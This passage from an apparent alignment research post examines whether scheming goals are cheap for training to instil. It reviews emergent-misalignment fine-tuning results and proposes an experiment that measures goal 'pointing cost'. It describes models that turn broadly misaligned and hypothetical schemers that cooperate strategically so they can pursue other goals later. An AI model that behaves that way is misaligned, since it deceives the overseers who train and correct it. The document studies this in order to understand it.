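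EDL averages over the inputs used for testing, which is a serious drawback for studying schemers. A rule that saves 1 bit on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 bits per example. A schemer may differ from an honest model only in rare situations, so EDL could be nearly the same for both. Researchers would have to include many such situations in the data to measure the difference. The current theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning.

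### Is a broad disposition cheaper than a narrow one?

Emergent misalignment allows a direct comparison between two dispositions that fit the same data. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to be harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule when training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No run meaningfully reduced broad misalignment while keeping training loss similar or lower.

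If the broad disposition is cheaper because the model already represents it, a tight limit on the update should favour it. Drake and Eberstadt found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws:

| LoRA rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave only about 0.3% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a partial substitute. However, the rank-1 model also learned less of the insecure coding, so the table can't be used to compare pointing costs. That would require a broad and a narrow model that fit the training data equally well.

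The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of data. Even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested adapters trained on harmful sports and financial advice in a 14-billion-parameter model. Rank-1 adapters removed about half of the model's measured preference for harmless tasks, and rank-32 adapters removed far more.

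A "small" change to the weights can mean a low-rank change or a short distance in parameter space, and the two had different effects. Drake and Eberstadt also trained all the weights on insecure code while penalising their squared distance from the starting point. The strongest penalty reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, but broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that the activation directions that carry a disposition needn't match the directions in which the weights change. Nadaf found a set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Removing the same directions from the weight updates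 had no effect. A probe could therefore find the right activation directions without showing which weights have to change, or by how much.

Nadaf also tested whether the persona is easy to learn because it lies in a flat region, where many parameter settings work equally well. Along the relevant directions in weight space, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does at an ordinary minimum. Overall, it rose about seven times as steeply as along random directions. At least in this model, flatness doesn't explain why the persona is easy to learn.

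### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compares the cost of a goal with earlier measurements of the concept behind it. An experiment could do this in seven steps:

1. Choose a few dozen pairs of goals whose concepts the model already represents. For a purchasing assistant, one pair could be "buy from the cheapest supplier" and "buy from the fastest supplier". Build one set of tasks in which the cheapest supplier is always the fastest, so that both goals earn the same reward, and another in which the goals conflict. Some pairs should combine an easily read concept that takes a large circuit with a less readable one that takes a small circuit.
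2. Before training, measure each concept's readout complexity at every layer, using V-information and online code length. Estimate the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. Also record how often the model already acts on each goal, because a familiar goal might be cheap for that reason alone.
3. Train a separate copy of the model towards each goal by reinforcement learning, using both sets of tasks. When the goals conflict, reward only the intended one. Limit the update to 1, 2, 4, 8 or more parameters, tune the learning rate for each limit, and repeat with different random directions.
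4. Record the smallest update that achieves 90% of the improvement from unrestricted training on new tasks where the goals conflict. This is the estimated pointing cost.
5. Test whether each model still pursues its goal when the usual method fails or the task looks unfamiliar.
6. Check which measurement from step 2 best predicts the cost for new pairs of goals.
7. Train fresh copies only on tasks where the goals agree, then see which goal they follow when the goals conflict.

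Steps 3 and 7 address different premises. Step 3 measures the cost of each goal, and step 7 tests whether training favors the goal with the lower cost when both earn the same reward.

The experiment would need to detect a difference of about three parameters, which is the size of Carlsmith's 50-bit advantage if each parameter has 16 bits. Doubling the limit each time could miss such a difference, so the researchers would have to add parameters one by one near the threshold. They would also need to repeat the experiment enough times to average out the variation from the random directions.

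To bring the experiment closer to scheming, some pairs should include a goal that the training tasks don't serve directly. The model could then earn reward only by working out that cooperating now will help it later. These pairs would measure the cost of both the goal and the extra reasoning.

| Result | What it would imply for the simplicity argument |
|---|---|
| Readout complexity predicts the cost | Probes could help to estimate pointing cost. The argument would need a schemer's goal that is easier to read than the developers' goal, although an assistant has good reason to make the latter easy to read |
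| Circuit size predicts the cost | Training can't fully reuse a concept that the model already computes. Complex goals such as honesty would be more expensive, as Hubinger's original argument assumes |
| Costs differ, but neither measure predicts them | Some schemer's goal could still be unusually cheap, as in Carlsmith's version of the argument, but researchers would have to measure the cost of each goal directly |
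| All goals cost about the same | A schemer would gain little from having a different goal, at least in the models tested |
| Costs differ, but training on the shared tasks doesn't prefer the cheaper goal | A cheap goal wouldn't make a schemer more likely, even if one exists |

### Objections to the experiment

Training can change behaviour without giving the model a goal. A small update might only make its answers longer or change their style. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further training could again switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Testing the purchasing assistant with unfamiliar obstacles would rule out some of these explanations, but an assistant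 with a broad enough set of habits could still pass.

Fine-tuning with a limited update may also have a different kind of effect from full training. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code, low-rank training moved the activations towards the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 with full fine-tuning. Researchers therefore can't assume that results from small adapters extend smoothly to larger updates. They could repeat the experiment with all weights trainable and a penalty on the size of the change, but they would have to define how to measure that size.

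Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned its concepts. If goals form while a model is still learning, it may not yet have a concept of honesty that training can turn into a goal, and a cruder concept may become the goal instead. Repeating the experiment on versions of the model saved during pretraining would show whether concepts keep the same ranking from easiest to hardest to turn into goals.

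Finally, today's models may not pursue goals in the sense that the argument about schemers requires. If they have only habits, as Belrose and Pope suggest, the experiment measures the cost of changing those habits. The result may not apply to a future system that plans towards a lasting goal.

Model size could also change the answer. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach the same share of their best performance. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, misalignment peaked at low rank with 32 billion parameters but not with 7 or 14 billion. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes to find out whether the costs of the two goals in a pair fall at the same rate.
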